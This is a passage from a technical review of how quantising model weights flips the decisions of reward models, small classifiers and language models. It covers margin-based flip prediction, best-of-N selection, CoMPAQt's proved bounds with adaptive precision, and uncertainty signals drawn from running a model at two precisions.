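The formula uses the same ν for every comparison, which may be part of the problem. Two programs that differ by one bug probably have similar scores, but their rounding errors are probably similar too and cancel in the difference, so both the margin and the noise would be small. Xiao and Cao measured this kind of cancellation in vector search, where both distances involve the same query. With the 2-bit code above, the error in a comparison had 2.4 to 7.4 times less variance than two independent errors would produce. For another data set, the factor was only 1.05 to 1.10. Cancellation alone would make the formula's estimates too high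 for both right and wrong decisions, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

Shewale and colleagues also tried letting margins shrink by a constant factor and shift by a constant amount, as in the previous section's linear relation. This improved the predictions in only 17 of the 30 cases.

The formula predicted too few flips in two of six cases with generative judges, where the margin is the difference between the model's scores for the tokens "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the answers. Some decisions flipped even though their margins were 3 to 5 times the noise scale, where the formula gives a flip probability of 0.13% or less. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B under INT4-RTN, 37.6% of decisions flipped, compared with a predicted 23.6%. An error that pushes many margins in the same direction could cause this, because the formula assumes that the average error is zero.

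Xiao and Cao prove a bound that holds for any distribution, without these assumptions. For any threshold t, the flip rate is at most the share of margins up to t plus the share of errors of size t or more. The bound can be very loose. For the smallest Skywork model under NF4, 24.9% of all comparisons had margins below 2ν, so the bound at that threshold is at least 24.9%. The actual flip rate on the same comparisons was 3.8%.

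#### Counting flips instead of predicting them

Counting flips on a sample of 200 RewardBench pairs predicted the flip rate on the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.99 percentage points, compared with 2.35 for the formula.

The formula did better when the sample differed from the data in use. Shewale and colleagues applied estimates from RewardBench to a set of adversarial comparisons, where margins were wider. The counted rate was off by 3.40 points on average, and the formula by 0.59. But a standard logistic curve fitted to the margins performed about as well, so the advantage comes from using the margin rather than from assuming Gaussian noise.

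The formula also doesn't change how comparisons rank by risk, since dividing every margin by the same ν keeps them in the same order. On RewardBench, ranking by margin separated flipped from unflipped decisions with an AUROC of 0.927.

### Why small models have more decisions at risk

The smallest Skywork model has both more rounding noise and more near-ties than the largest.

Under NF4, ν was 1.31 for the 0.6-billion-weight model and 0.92 for the 8-billion-weight model, measured on RewardBench and the adversarial comparisons together, so the window was about 30% narrower for the larger model. If small margins had been equally common in both models, the share of comparisons inside the window would have fallen from 24.9% to about 17.5%. It actually fell to 7.0%, so small margins must also have been much rarer in the larger model. The units of the scores may differ between the models, which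 would affect how much of the fall is attributed to each factor but not the share inside the window.

A reward model can therefore also make more consistent decisions without more precise weights, if it scores good and bad answers further apart.

Reducing the average rounding error is a less reliable remedy, because a method can reproduce scores well on average and still change the order of close candidates. In the layers that Shewale and colleagues checked, GPTQ's error in Llama-3.2-1B was about a third of INT4-RTN's, yet GPTQ flipped 9.18% of the model's decisions, compared with 7.04% for INT4-RTN. Xiao and Cao similarly found that rotating the data before compression raised the rank correlation between exact and approximate distances from 0.75 to 0.91, but also raised the share of flipped comparisons between the nearest item and its rivals from 5.83% to 8.81%.

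### Choosing the best of 64 answers

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N makes near-ties for first place more common. If scores were normally distributed, two random answers would be 1.13 standard deviations apart on average, but the two best of 64 would be 0.38 apart.

To test this, Shewale and colleagues gave six quantised reward models and their 16-bit originals the same 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. "Different selection" in the table means that a quantised model and its original picked different solutions.

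| Reward model and method | Different selection, all problems | Different selection, no tie for first place | Different final answer | Accuracy lost, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 50.3% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 0.8 (−0.1 to 1.7) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 61.4% | 42.7% | 6.6% | 0.7 (−0.5 to 1.9) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NF4 | 66.2% | 47.7% | 7.1% | 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.2) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, INT4-RTN | 82.1% | 65.7% | 9.6% | 1.2 (−0.4 to 2.8) |
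| GRM-gemma2-2B, NF4 | 21.1% | 14.6% | 2.6% | −0.1 (−0.8 to 0.7) |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, INT4-RTN | 28.9% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.4 (−0.5 to 1.4) |

The preprint reports that the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the model whose RewardBench accuracy barely moved under NF4, picked different solutions on 50.3% of problems. It also gives a lower figure, 34.5%, which leaves out cases where at least one version had several solutions tied for first place, because the tie-breaking rule may have caused those differences. The abstract's range of 14.6% to 65.7% for all six models also leaves out ties.

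Ties are common because the 16-bit format is coarse. For example, it can represent numbers between 8 and 16 only in steps of 1/16. The 64 candidates for a problem therefore had only 32 to 39 different scores, and 12 to 15% of problems had a tie for first place. The 34.5% figure is better for judging how quantisation affects the model's preferences. The 50.3% figure is more relevant for estimating how often users would see a different text, as long as the system breaks ties in the same way.

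When the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B picked different solutions, both solutions reached the same final answer 90.7% of the time. Candidates with nearly equal scores are often correct solutions worded differently. Of the 503 changed selections, about 14 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 6 did the reverse, which accounts for the 0.8-point drop in accuracy.

None of the accuracy losses in the table is clearly different from zero. Shewale and colleagues also tested smaller numbers of candidates. Four of their 24 intervals excluded zero, all favouring the original model, by 0.33 to 1.03 points. The loss therefore seems small, but the experiment was not large enough to show that there is none. Mathematics may also be a favourable case, because many different texts can contain the same correct number, whereas in creative writing or advice a different text is a different answer.

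Across the six models, changed selections correlated more strongly with the flip rate on RewardBench (rank correlation 0.89) than with the change in accuracy (0.77). Six models are too few to establish that the flip rate is the better predictor, but in one comparison, GRM-gemma2-2B under INT4-RTN lost 28 times as much accuracy on RewardBench as Llama-3.2-1B under NF4, yet changed fewer selections.

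### Persuasive wrong answers

Liu and colleagues explain that choosing the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high by mistake, and that a larger N gives more chances to find one. Rounding adds another source of such mistakes.

Shewale and colleagues tested for this effect on 1,260 problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones written to be persuasive. The smallest Skywork model ranked a wrong solution first on 5.9% of the problems at 16 bits and on 10.5% under INT4-RTN. The 8-billion-weight model's results hardly changed. Across the four Skywork models smaller than that, INT4-RTN turned 146 correct choices into wrong ones and corrected 54 wrong ones.

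Random errors can spoil more decisions than they correct, because more decisions are correct to begin with. On RewardBench and the adversarial comparisons together, the smallest model under INT4-RTN had 2,511 comparisons inside the vulnerability window. About 2,064 were originally correct, and 16.1% of these flipped, which spoiled 332 decisions. Of the 447 that were originally wrong, 30.7% flipped, which corrected 137. As in Dutta and colleagues' tests, wrong decisions were more likely to flip, but correct ones were nearly five times as common.

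It does not explain every result. In the same four Skywork models, NF4 made 73 correct choices wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones, but in the two GRM models it made only 13 wrong and corrected 41. Among generative judges with 7 billion weights, NF4 made Qwen2.5 worse and Mistral better. The average shift in margin on RewardBench did not reliably predict whether a model would improve or get worse. An engineer therefore has to test each combination of model and method on data similar to what the model will handle in use.

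### Re-scoring the close comparisons

Since flips occur mainly when margins are small, a system can use the quantised model for most of the scoring and a more precise one for close decisions. In Shewale and colleagues' version, a quantised model scores all candidates. A full-precision model then re-scores the leader and every candidate whose score is within τν of the leader's, where τ is a number the engineer chooses.

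The test of the rule used 32 candidates per problem, with the smallest Skywork model under INT4-RTN for the first scoring and the 8-billion-weight model for re-scoring. The small model alone picked a correct solution on 80.03% of the problems, and the large model alone on 81.77%. With τ = 0.5, the combination reached 81.49%, which is 84% of the large model's gain over the small one.

The large model took 5.03 times as long per candidate as the small one, so scoring every candidate with the small model takes about 20% of the time needed to score them all with the large one. Re-scoring the leader and 25.3% of the others with the large model adds about another 28%, for an estimated time saving of 52.5%. Shewale and colleagues did not time the complete system. In a second test, the two GRM models took equally long, so re-scoring could not save time.

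Part of the gain comes from using a better model, not from undoing the rounding. Re-scoring with the small model's own 16-bit version recovered 0.79 of the 0.99 points of accuracy lost to quantisation.

A simpler rule, top-k, worked at least as well. It re-scores a fixed number k of the highest-scoring candidates and does not need ν. With the same number of candidates re-scored, it was 0.35 points more accurate, although the interval for the difference reaches zero. It picked the same solution as the large model alone on 59.5% of the problems, compared with 56.1% for the margin rule and 36.5% for re-scoring random candidates.

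Both rules re-score the top k candidates. The margin rule re-scores every candidate within a fixed distance of the leader, so its k varies from problem to problem. The results suggest that varying k in this way brings no benefit.

### Attempts that failed

Shewale and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise directly with MarginTune, a method that adjusts the rounding steps so that the quantised model reproduces the original margins. It lowered ν by 11 to 19% for INT4-RTN and undid 25 to 35% of the additional errors on the adversarial problems. When they started from GPTQ, however, ν changed by −2% to +7% and the choices did not improve. They could not establish that targeting margins was better than matching scores.

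Stronger adversaries reduced the effect of quantisation. In this test, a 32-billion-weight model wrote the wrong solutions, and the three most attractive ones were kept for each problem. Across 1,540 problems, no reward model became significantly worse after quantisation. Many of these wrong solutions already scored higher than the correct one at full precision, so rounding had fewer correct decisions to reverse.

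The preprint is recent, and its authors disclose that they used a language model extensively to write the text and analysis code, though they checked the results themselves. They have released the scores and code, so others can repeat the calculations. The experiments cover only 4-bit weights and two families of reward models, and a single language model generated all the candidates for best-of-N selection.

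## CoMPAQt: finding doubtful inputs at run time and using more bits

Re-scoring close answers recovered most of a small reward model's lost accuracy, but it did not guarantee that any single choice matched the larger model's. CoMPAQt, a system by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, offers such a guarantee for small classifiers. It calculates in advance how large the quantised network's margin must be to rule out a label flip. The device accepts a label if its margin is larger than this threshold, and otherwise passes the input to a network with more bits.

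### A threshold for each class

Let N be the full-precision network and N_q the quantised one. For a class c, the bound d_c is the largest margin that N_q gives to any input that it puts in class c and N puts in a different class:

d_c = max over x of [ margin of N_q at x ], subject to N_q(x) = c and N(x) ≠ c

The maximum covers every possible input with values between 0 and 1, not just those in a test set. If N_q outputs c with a margin above d_c, then N must also output c, because otherwise the input would be a flip with a margin above the maximum. An input with a smaller margin is doubtful because its label may have changed.

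The device can apply this test because it has already calculated the quantised network's scores. Margin-relaxed robustness instead depends on the full-precision network's confidence, so a device would have to run that network to check whether the guarantee covers an input.

For the two-weight classifier from the first section, rounding the weights gave a score of 0.6·x₁ − 0.5·x₂ − 0.05, and every flip went from A to B. The bound for A is therefore 0, and every A from the quantised classifier is safe. Among the inputs that flip to B, the largest margins occur next to (0.839, 1), where the full-precision classifier has a tie and the quantised one has a margin of 0.047, which is the bound for B.

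The input (0.6, 0.65) has a quantised margin of 0.015, so the test marks it as doubtful, and its label did flip. The test also marks (0.6, 0.7), which has a margin of 0.04, as doubtful, although both classifiers label it B. If both coordinates range from 0 to 1, the test marks about 8% of all possible inputs as doubtful, twice the 4% that flip.

A test based on a limit on score changes would be cruder. Rounding changes this classifier's score by at most 0.05, so the threshold would be 0.05 for both classes, and the test would mark some A labels as doubtful unnecessarily. With several classes, d_c is likewise at most 2η, where η is the largest change in any score.

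### Calculating the bound

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe the quantised and full-precision networks in a single mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities with a quantity to maximise, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Both networks receive the same unknown input. The constraints require the quantised network to choose class c with a margin of at least d, and the full-precision network to score some other class at least as high as c. The solver searches for the largest possible d.

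Both sets of weights are known, so the program contains no products of two unknowns. A full-precision ReLU neuron needs one 0-or-1 variable, which records whether the neuron is on. A neuron quantised to b bits needs b + 2 such variables to describe its staircase-shaped output exactly. An 8-bit network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each would need 1,000 of these variables.

CoMPAQt replaces the staircase with a parallelogram that extends half a rounding step above and below the unrounded value. This leaves at most two 0-or-1 variables per neuron, one for whether the neuron is on and one for whether its output is clipped at the top of the grid. CoMPAQt drops the second variable if the output cannot reach the top of the grid, or if a trapezoid drawn around the clipped part is accurate enough.

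The band includes outputs that the real network cannot produce. Allowing more outputs can only raise the maximum, so the relaxed bound may be larger than necessary but still rules out flips above it. (The printed formula for the trapezoid has a small gap. If a neuron's largest possible value exceeds the top of the grid by less than half a step, the formula excludes some real outputs. The problem does not affect grids wide enough to avoid clipping.)

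CoMPAQt also gives the solver limits on how far apart the outputs of matching neurons in the two networks can be. In the small 4-bit network from the first section, one neuron multiplies its inputs by 0.9 and 0.4. Rounding the inputs changes its sum by up to 0.044 in either direction, and rounding the output changes it by up to 0.033 in either direction. Rounding 0.9 to 14/15 adds at most 0.033. The quantised output is therefore at most 0.08 below the original and at most 0.11 above. With these limits, the solver can discard many combinations early.

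For a 16-bit network that predicts credit card defaults, the exact description without the limits gave an average bound of 5.54 after an hour and a half. Adding them reduced the bound to 0.23. Replacing the staircases with bands and trapezoids kept the bound at 0.23 and cut the time from 1.46 to 0.46 hours.

### When the solver runs out of time

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen stop the solver after 1.5 hours per class. It then returns the largest margin it has found for a flipped input and a proven upper limit on the margin of any flipped input. Only the upper limit is safe to use as d_c, because the solver may have missed a flipped input with a larger margin.

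The paper states that the solver returns valid bounds when it times out on the smaller programs that compare matching neurons, which have ten seconds each. The results indicate that the same is true of the main program. The search that gave the credit network's bound of 5.54 ran out of time, and a later search showed that the average margin of the flips cannot exceed about 0.23. The solver therefore cannot have found flips with an average margin of 5.54, so this number must be a valid upper limit that the timeout made looser.

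Timeouts were common. Without quantisation-aware training, the average time per class was the full 1.5-hour limit in half of the 36 combinations of network, grid and precision.

### Passing doubtful inputs to more bits

In *adaptive precision refinement*, the device stores versions of the network quantised at several precisions, along with the full-precision network. It runs the lowest precision first and accepts the label if the margin is above the bound for that class. Otherwise, it moves to the lowest precision whose bound is below the current margin.

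Suppose the bounds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network gives this class a margin of 2. The margin is below 10, so the label is doubtful. The device skips the 12-bit network, because the input would probably not meet its bound of 5 either, and runs the 16-bit one. If the new margin is above the 16-bit bound for the class that this network chooses, the device returns that class. If not, it runs the full-precision network.

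Skipping a network relies on a guess that the margin will stay about the same. A wrong guess wastes some computation but cannot produce a wrong label, because the device always checks the margin of the network it ran. Every answer therefore matches the full-precision network's, either because the match is proved or because that network produced the answer. CoMPAQt gets around the result that almost no network can satisfy the strict definition of robustness, because the device does not use the labels that the quantised network still changes.

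Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe their guarantee of consistent labels as the first of its kind. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* also claims to preserve the class of every input, by choosing a sufficient precision before deployment. A fixed quantised network can do this only if rounding leaves the decision boundary exactly where it was or the permitted inputs exclude near-ties.

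### Proved and actual agreement

The table shows results for three networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The Adult network uses census records to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and the Credit network predicts card defaults. "Proved" is the share of test inputs whose margin is above the bound, and "actual" is the share whose label stays the same.

| Network | Bits | Average bound | Proved | Actual |
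|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8 | 1.47 | 64.05% | 98.69% |
| Adult | 12 | 0.11 | 96.27% | 99.94% |
| Adult | 16 | 0.007 | 99.67% | 99.99% |
| Credit | 8 | 0.93 | 80.75% | 99.82% |
| Credit | 12 | 0.08 | 99.04% | 99.99% |
| Credit | 16 | 0.005 | 99.9% | 100% |
| MNIST | 8 | 1.85 | 13.95% | 98.66% |
| MNIST | 12 | 0.16 | 90.98% | 99.91% |
| MNIST | 16 | 0.012 | 99.42% | 99.99% |

The gap is widest for MNIST at 8 bits. Of 10,000 test images, about 8,600 are doubtful, but only 134 change label. Fewer than 2% of the doubtful images therefore need correcting.

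One reason is that the bound covers every possible pattern of grey values, and most of these patterns look nothing like a digit. One meaningless pattern whose label flips with a large margin raises the threshold for all real digits in that class. Timeouts and the bands around the staircases can raise it further. More bits help because the bound shrinks almost in proportion to the rounding step. Going from 8 to 12 bits makes the step 16 times smaller and the bound 12 to 13 times smaller.

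Quantisation-aware training also lowered the bound in most cases. For a convolutional Credit network at 8 bits, it raised the proved share from 75.3% to 95.5%. But on one type of grid, it lowered the share for the Adult network from 64.4% to 52.1%.

### What the corrections cost

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure the computation in a multiplication by the product of the two numbers' bit widths, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as 8 × 8 = 64 and a full-precision one as 24 × 24 = 576, since a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. Running the 8-bit and 16-bit networks on the same input counts as 64 + 256 = 320 per multiplication, the same as running a single 17.9-bit network. They call this equivalent bit width the effective number of bits.

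| Network | Effective bits, starting at 8 | Starting at 12 | Starting at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10.91 | 12.43 | 16.05 |
| Credit | 9.64 | 12.11 | 16.01 |
| MNIST | 14.6 | 13.34 | 16.14 |

For MNIST, starting at 8 bits takes more computation than starting at 12, because 86% of the images go through the 8-bit network and then need another one. Starting at 12 bits takes 3.2 times less computation than full precision. Across all the networks quantised after training, starting at 8 bits took on average 4.27 times less computation than full precision and 2.1 times more than an 8-bit network alone.

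These figures describe arithmetic, not measured time or energy. Ordinary processors multiply integers of 8, 16 or 32 bits, so a 12-bit network would probably take as much time and energy as a 16-bit one unless the hardware were built for 12-bit arithmetic.

The guarantee also covers unusual inputs, which is useful because Hu and colleagues found that fog greatly increased the number of flips in a digit classifier. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen added snow, noise, blur and compression artefacts to the MNIST test images. A convolutional network that started at 8 bits used an average of 13.75 effective bits on these images, almost the same as the 13.9 it used on the originals.

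### An ensemble with a weaker guarantee

The second correction avoids high-precision networks by training several networks for the same task from different random starting points and quantising them all to the same number of bits. Each has its own bounds, calculated against its full-precision version. The device runs the quantised networks one at a time, starting with the original, and stops when one has a margin above its bound. It returns that network's label with the flag "True". If none passes, it returns the first network's label with the flag "False".

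"True" therefore proves only that the network that answered agrees with its own full-precision version. The label is guaranteed to match the original full-precision network's only if the first network answered, because separately trained networks can disagree even without rounding. The ensemble can even introduce a flip. If the first network gives the original label with a small margin and the second confidently gives a different one, the device returns the second label and marks it "True". The paper's theorem that the ensemble adds no inconsistencies does not follow from the algorithm.

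In the published results for a convolutional Credit network at 8 bits, the first network passed its test on 94.83% of inputs, and at least one of four networks passed on 99.97%, with only 8.37 effective bits. The paper describes both figures as consistency with the full-precision classifier, but only the 94.83% is proved for the original network.

### Memory and network size

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen recommend adaptive refinement for devices that have room for high-precision networks but need to save computation. The MNIST network has about 42,200 weights, which take 42 KB at 8 bits, 63 KB at 12, 84 KB at 16 and 169 KB at full precision. Storing all four versions takes 359 KB, more than twice as much as the full-precision network. That would use most or all of the 250 to 500 KB usually available on a larger microcontroller. The Arduino Uno's chip has too little flash memory even for the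 8-bit version.

A single 16-bit copy could also supply the lower precisions if the device ignored the last bits of each weight. This would reduce the total to about 253 KB, but CoMPAQt would have to calculate new bounds for the shortened weights. The full-precision network would still have to be available for the roughly 0.6% of test images that fail the 16-bit test.

The ensemble, which its designers recommend for very constrained devices, often saves no memory either. Four 8-bit networks take as much space as one 32-bit network, and four 12-bit networks take 50% more. Storing the full-precision network beside an 8-bit one gives the stronger guarantee and takes 25% more space than the four 8-bit networks, but less than the four 12-bit ones. The ensemble is more attractive when the chip has no floating-point hardware or when two or three networks are enough.

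Solver time limits the method to small networks. The largest networks tested have two hidden layers of 50 neurons or two convolutional layers, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ran the solver on 32 processor cores. For the MNIST network in the table, calculating the bounds for ten classes at three precisions takes about 25 hours if the classes run one after another. This calculation happens only once, before deployment, but any further training changes the weights and invalidates the bounds. The proof also assumes that the device calculates exactly what the program describes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave hardware noise and bit flips to future work.

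### Aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu system tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* proposes it as a test of complete control systems, in which each instruction moves the aircraft and so affects the next input. A single label flip can therefore change the rest of the flight.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen trained five networks for this task, each with two hidden layers of 25 neurons. Every second, one of them chose either no action or a weak or strong turn left or right. Because successive inputs are similar, CoMPAQt usually started with the precision that had been enough a second earlier. In 10,000 simulated encounters of 300 seconds each, the aircraft followed exactly the same paths as with full precision, while CoMPAQt used 9.76 effective bits, about a sixth as many as full precision.

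Networks with a fixed precision did not always follow these paths. The paper gives average "path differences" of 4,669 feet at 16 bits, 18,202 at 12, 72,104 at 8 and 1,295,527 at 4. Its summary figure of 65.83 miles is the mean of these four numbers. The 4-bit networks account for 93% of that figure, and the mean without them is 6.0 miles.

Even these distances are doubtful. In one encounter in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), the aircraft flies at 964 feet per second. Two aircraft flying in opposite directions at this speed would be 578,400 feet apart after 300 seconds, less than half the 4-bit figure. The CoMPAQt paper does not define the path difference, which may be a sum over all 300 seconds. If so, the average separation would be about 4,300 feet at 4 bits, 240 feet at 8, 61 feet at 12 and 16 feet at 16. The figures are safe to use for ranking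 the precisions, but not as distances between aircraft.

In one encounter, the aircraft took a completely different path with 4-bit networks and came within 500 feet of the other aircraft. With 8-bit networks, it also took a different path but kept a safe distance.

A system that agrees with the full-precision networks can still be unsafe, because those networks can also be wrong. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* found an encounter in which the system kept advising a right turn in the final seconds before a collision, although changing the advice then could apparently have prevented it.

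### More bits for uncertain words

Language models are far too large for CoMPAQt's solver. A program can still compare the quantised model's margin with a threshold, but the threshold comes from sample data instead of a proof.

*Precision on Demand* tests this on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, using school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The computer stores one 8-bit copy of the weights and normally reads only the first 4 bits of each. If the result looks uncertain, it repeats the step with all 8 bits. Unlike CoMPAQt's separate networks, this needs no extra storage. The 8-bit model is the reference.

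The experiment compared both precisions at 36,724 steps on text the 8-bit model had written. The preferred token changed at 3.79% of these steps. The table shows two rules for deciding which steps to repeat, with thresholds chosen on 32 other problems so that each rule would select about 15% of steps. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens.

| Rule | Steps repeated | Flips caught | Repeated steps that were flips |
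|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 14.7% | 94% | 24.2% |
| High entropy | 14.9% | 78% | 19.8% |

The margin catches flips better than entropy does, as expected, since a flip depends mainly on the two leading tokens. Entropy can be high even when the leading token is well ahead of the second, because many unlikely tokens share some probability. The margin rule still missed about 80 flips in 150 solutions. When the 4-bit model wrote its own solutions, it typically departed from the 8-bit text within the first few tokens, so one missed flip can affect almost the whole answer.

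The effect on final answers is uncertain. On 150 problems, accuracy was 64.0% at 8 bits, 55.3% at 4 bits, 66.0% with the margin rule and 62.7% with the entropy rule. The 95% interval for the difference between the margin rule and the 8-bit model is −5.3 to +9.3 points. The margin rule did significantly better than the 4-bit model, but it was the best of ten tested settings, so its measured accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

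The savings are small because the last layer stays at 16 bits, so a 4-bit step still reads 72% as much data as an 8-bit step. Each repeated step also reads all the data of an 8-bit step, so the method stops saving anything when it repeats more than about 28% of steps. When the margin rule repeated 15% of steps, the method read 13% less data than running only 8-bit steps. The study simulated the rounding and counted the data read, but did not measure speed.

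Speculative decoding, described earlier, saves slightly more work under the same assumptions, and with greedy decoding it always produces the same text as the 8-bit model. If the 4-bit version proposes four tokens at a time, its four passes and one full 8-bit pass take as much work as about 3.87 full passes. They produce 4.58 tokens on average, which is 0.845 of a full pass per token. This leaves out the work of managing rejected tokens. If that work is small, there is little reason to use a method that misses some flips.

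### Disagreement as a warning of error

A device that stores a model at two precisions could also run both copies and treat disagreement as a warning that the answer may be wrong. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this idea on 8,398 multiple-choice questions with two Qwen3 models. An 8-bit copy answered each question, and the warning score was one minus the probability that a copy with fewer bits assigned to that answer.

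The table gives each score's AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones, measured on half of the questions. Khan and T used the other half to choose the second copy's precision, and 6 bits worked best for both models. Compute is in units of one 8-bit pass.

| Score | Extra cost | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
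| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement after reordering the options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The second copy was therefore no better than the entropy, which requires no extra computation. Combining the two raised AUROC by 0.009 for the smaller model and by 0.003 for the larger one, and the interval for the larger model included zero. The disagreement score gave mostly the same information as the entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.83 in the smaller model.

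Two copies of the same weights share most of their mistakes. On one question about developed countries, the smaller model's 8-bit copy gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.972, and the 6-bit copy gave it 0.961. The margin was too wide for rounding to overturn, so both copies made the same mistake. Disagreement between copies mainly identifies near-ties, where the chosen answer can be right or wrong. The smaller model's 6-bit copy changed 15.8% of the answers but was about as accurate as the 8-bit copy (49.8% compared with 49.5%).

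A much coarser second copy gives a worse warning. At 3 bits, the smaller model answered almost at random, and a score based on the difference between the two sets of probabilities had an AUROC of 0.41, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The difference was largest for confident answers, which were more often correct. Random noise with the same average size as 4-bit rounding errors worked about as well as the rounding, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 for three noisy copies and 0.55 for the rounded one. Khan and T therefore found no evidence that quantisation provides a special signal.

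If a larger model is available, the extra computation needed to measure disagreement is better used to run the larger model on more questions. When the smaller model handed over the 20% of questions with the most disagreement, accuracy was 54.7%. With the same total computation, choosing questions by entropy made it possible to send 44% of them to the larger model, and accuracy reached 59.3%. Khan and T advise against relying on any of these scores alone where a guarantee is necessary.
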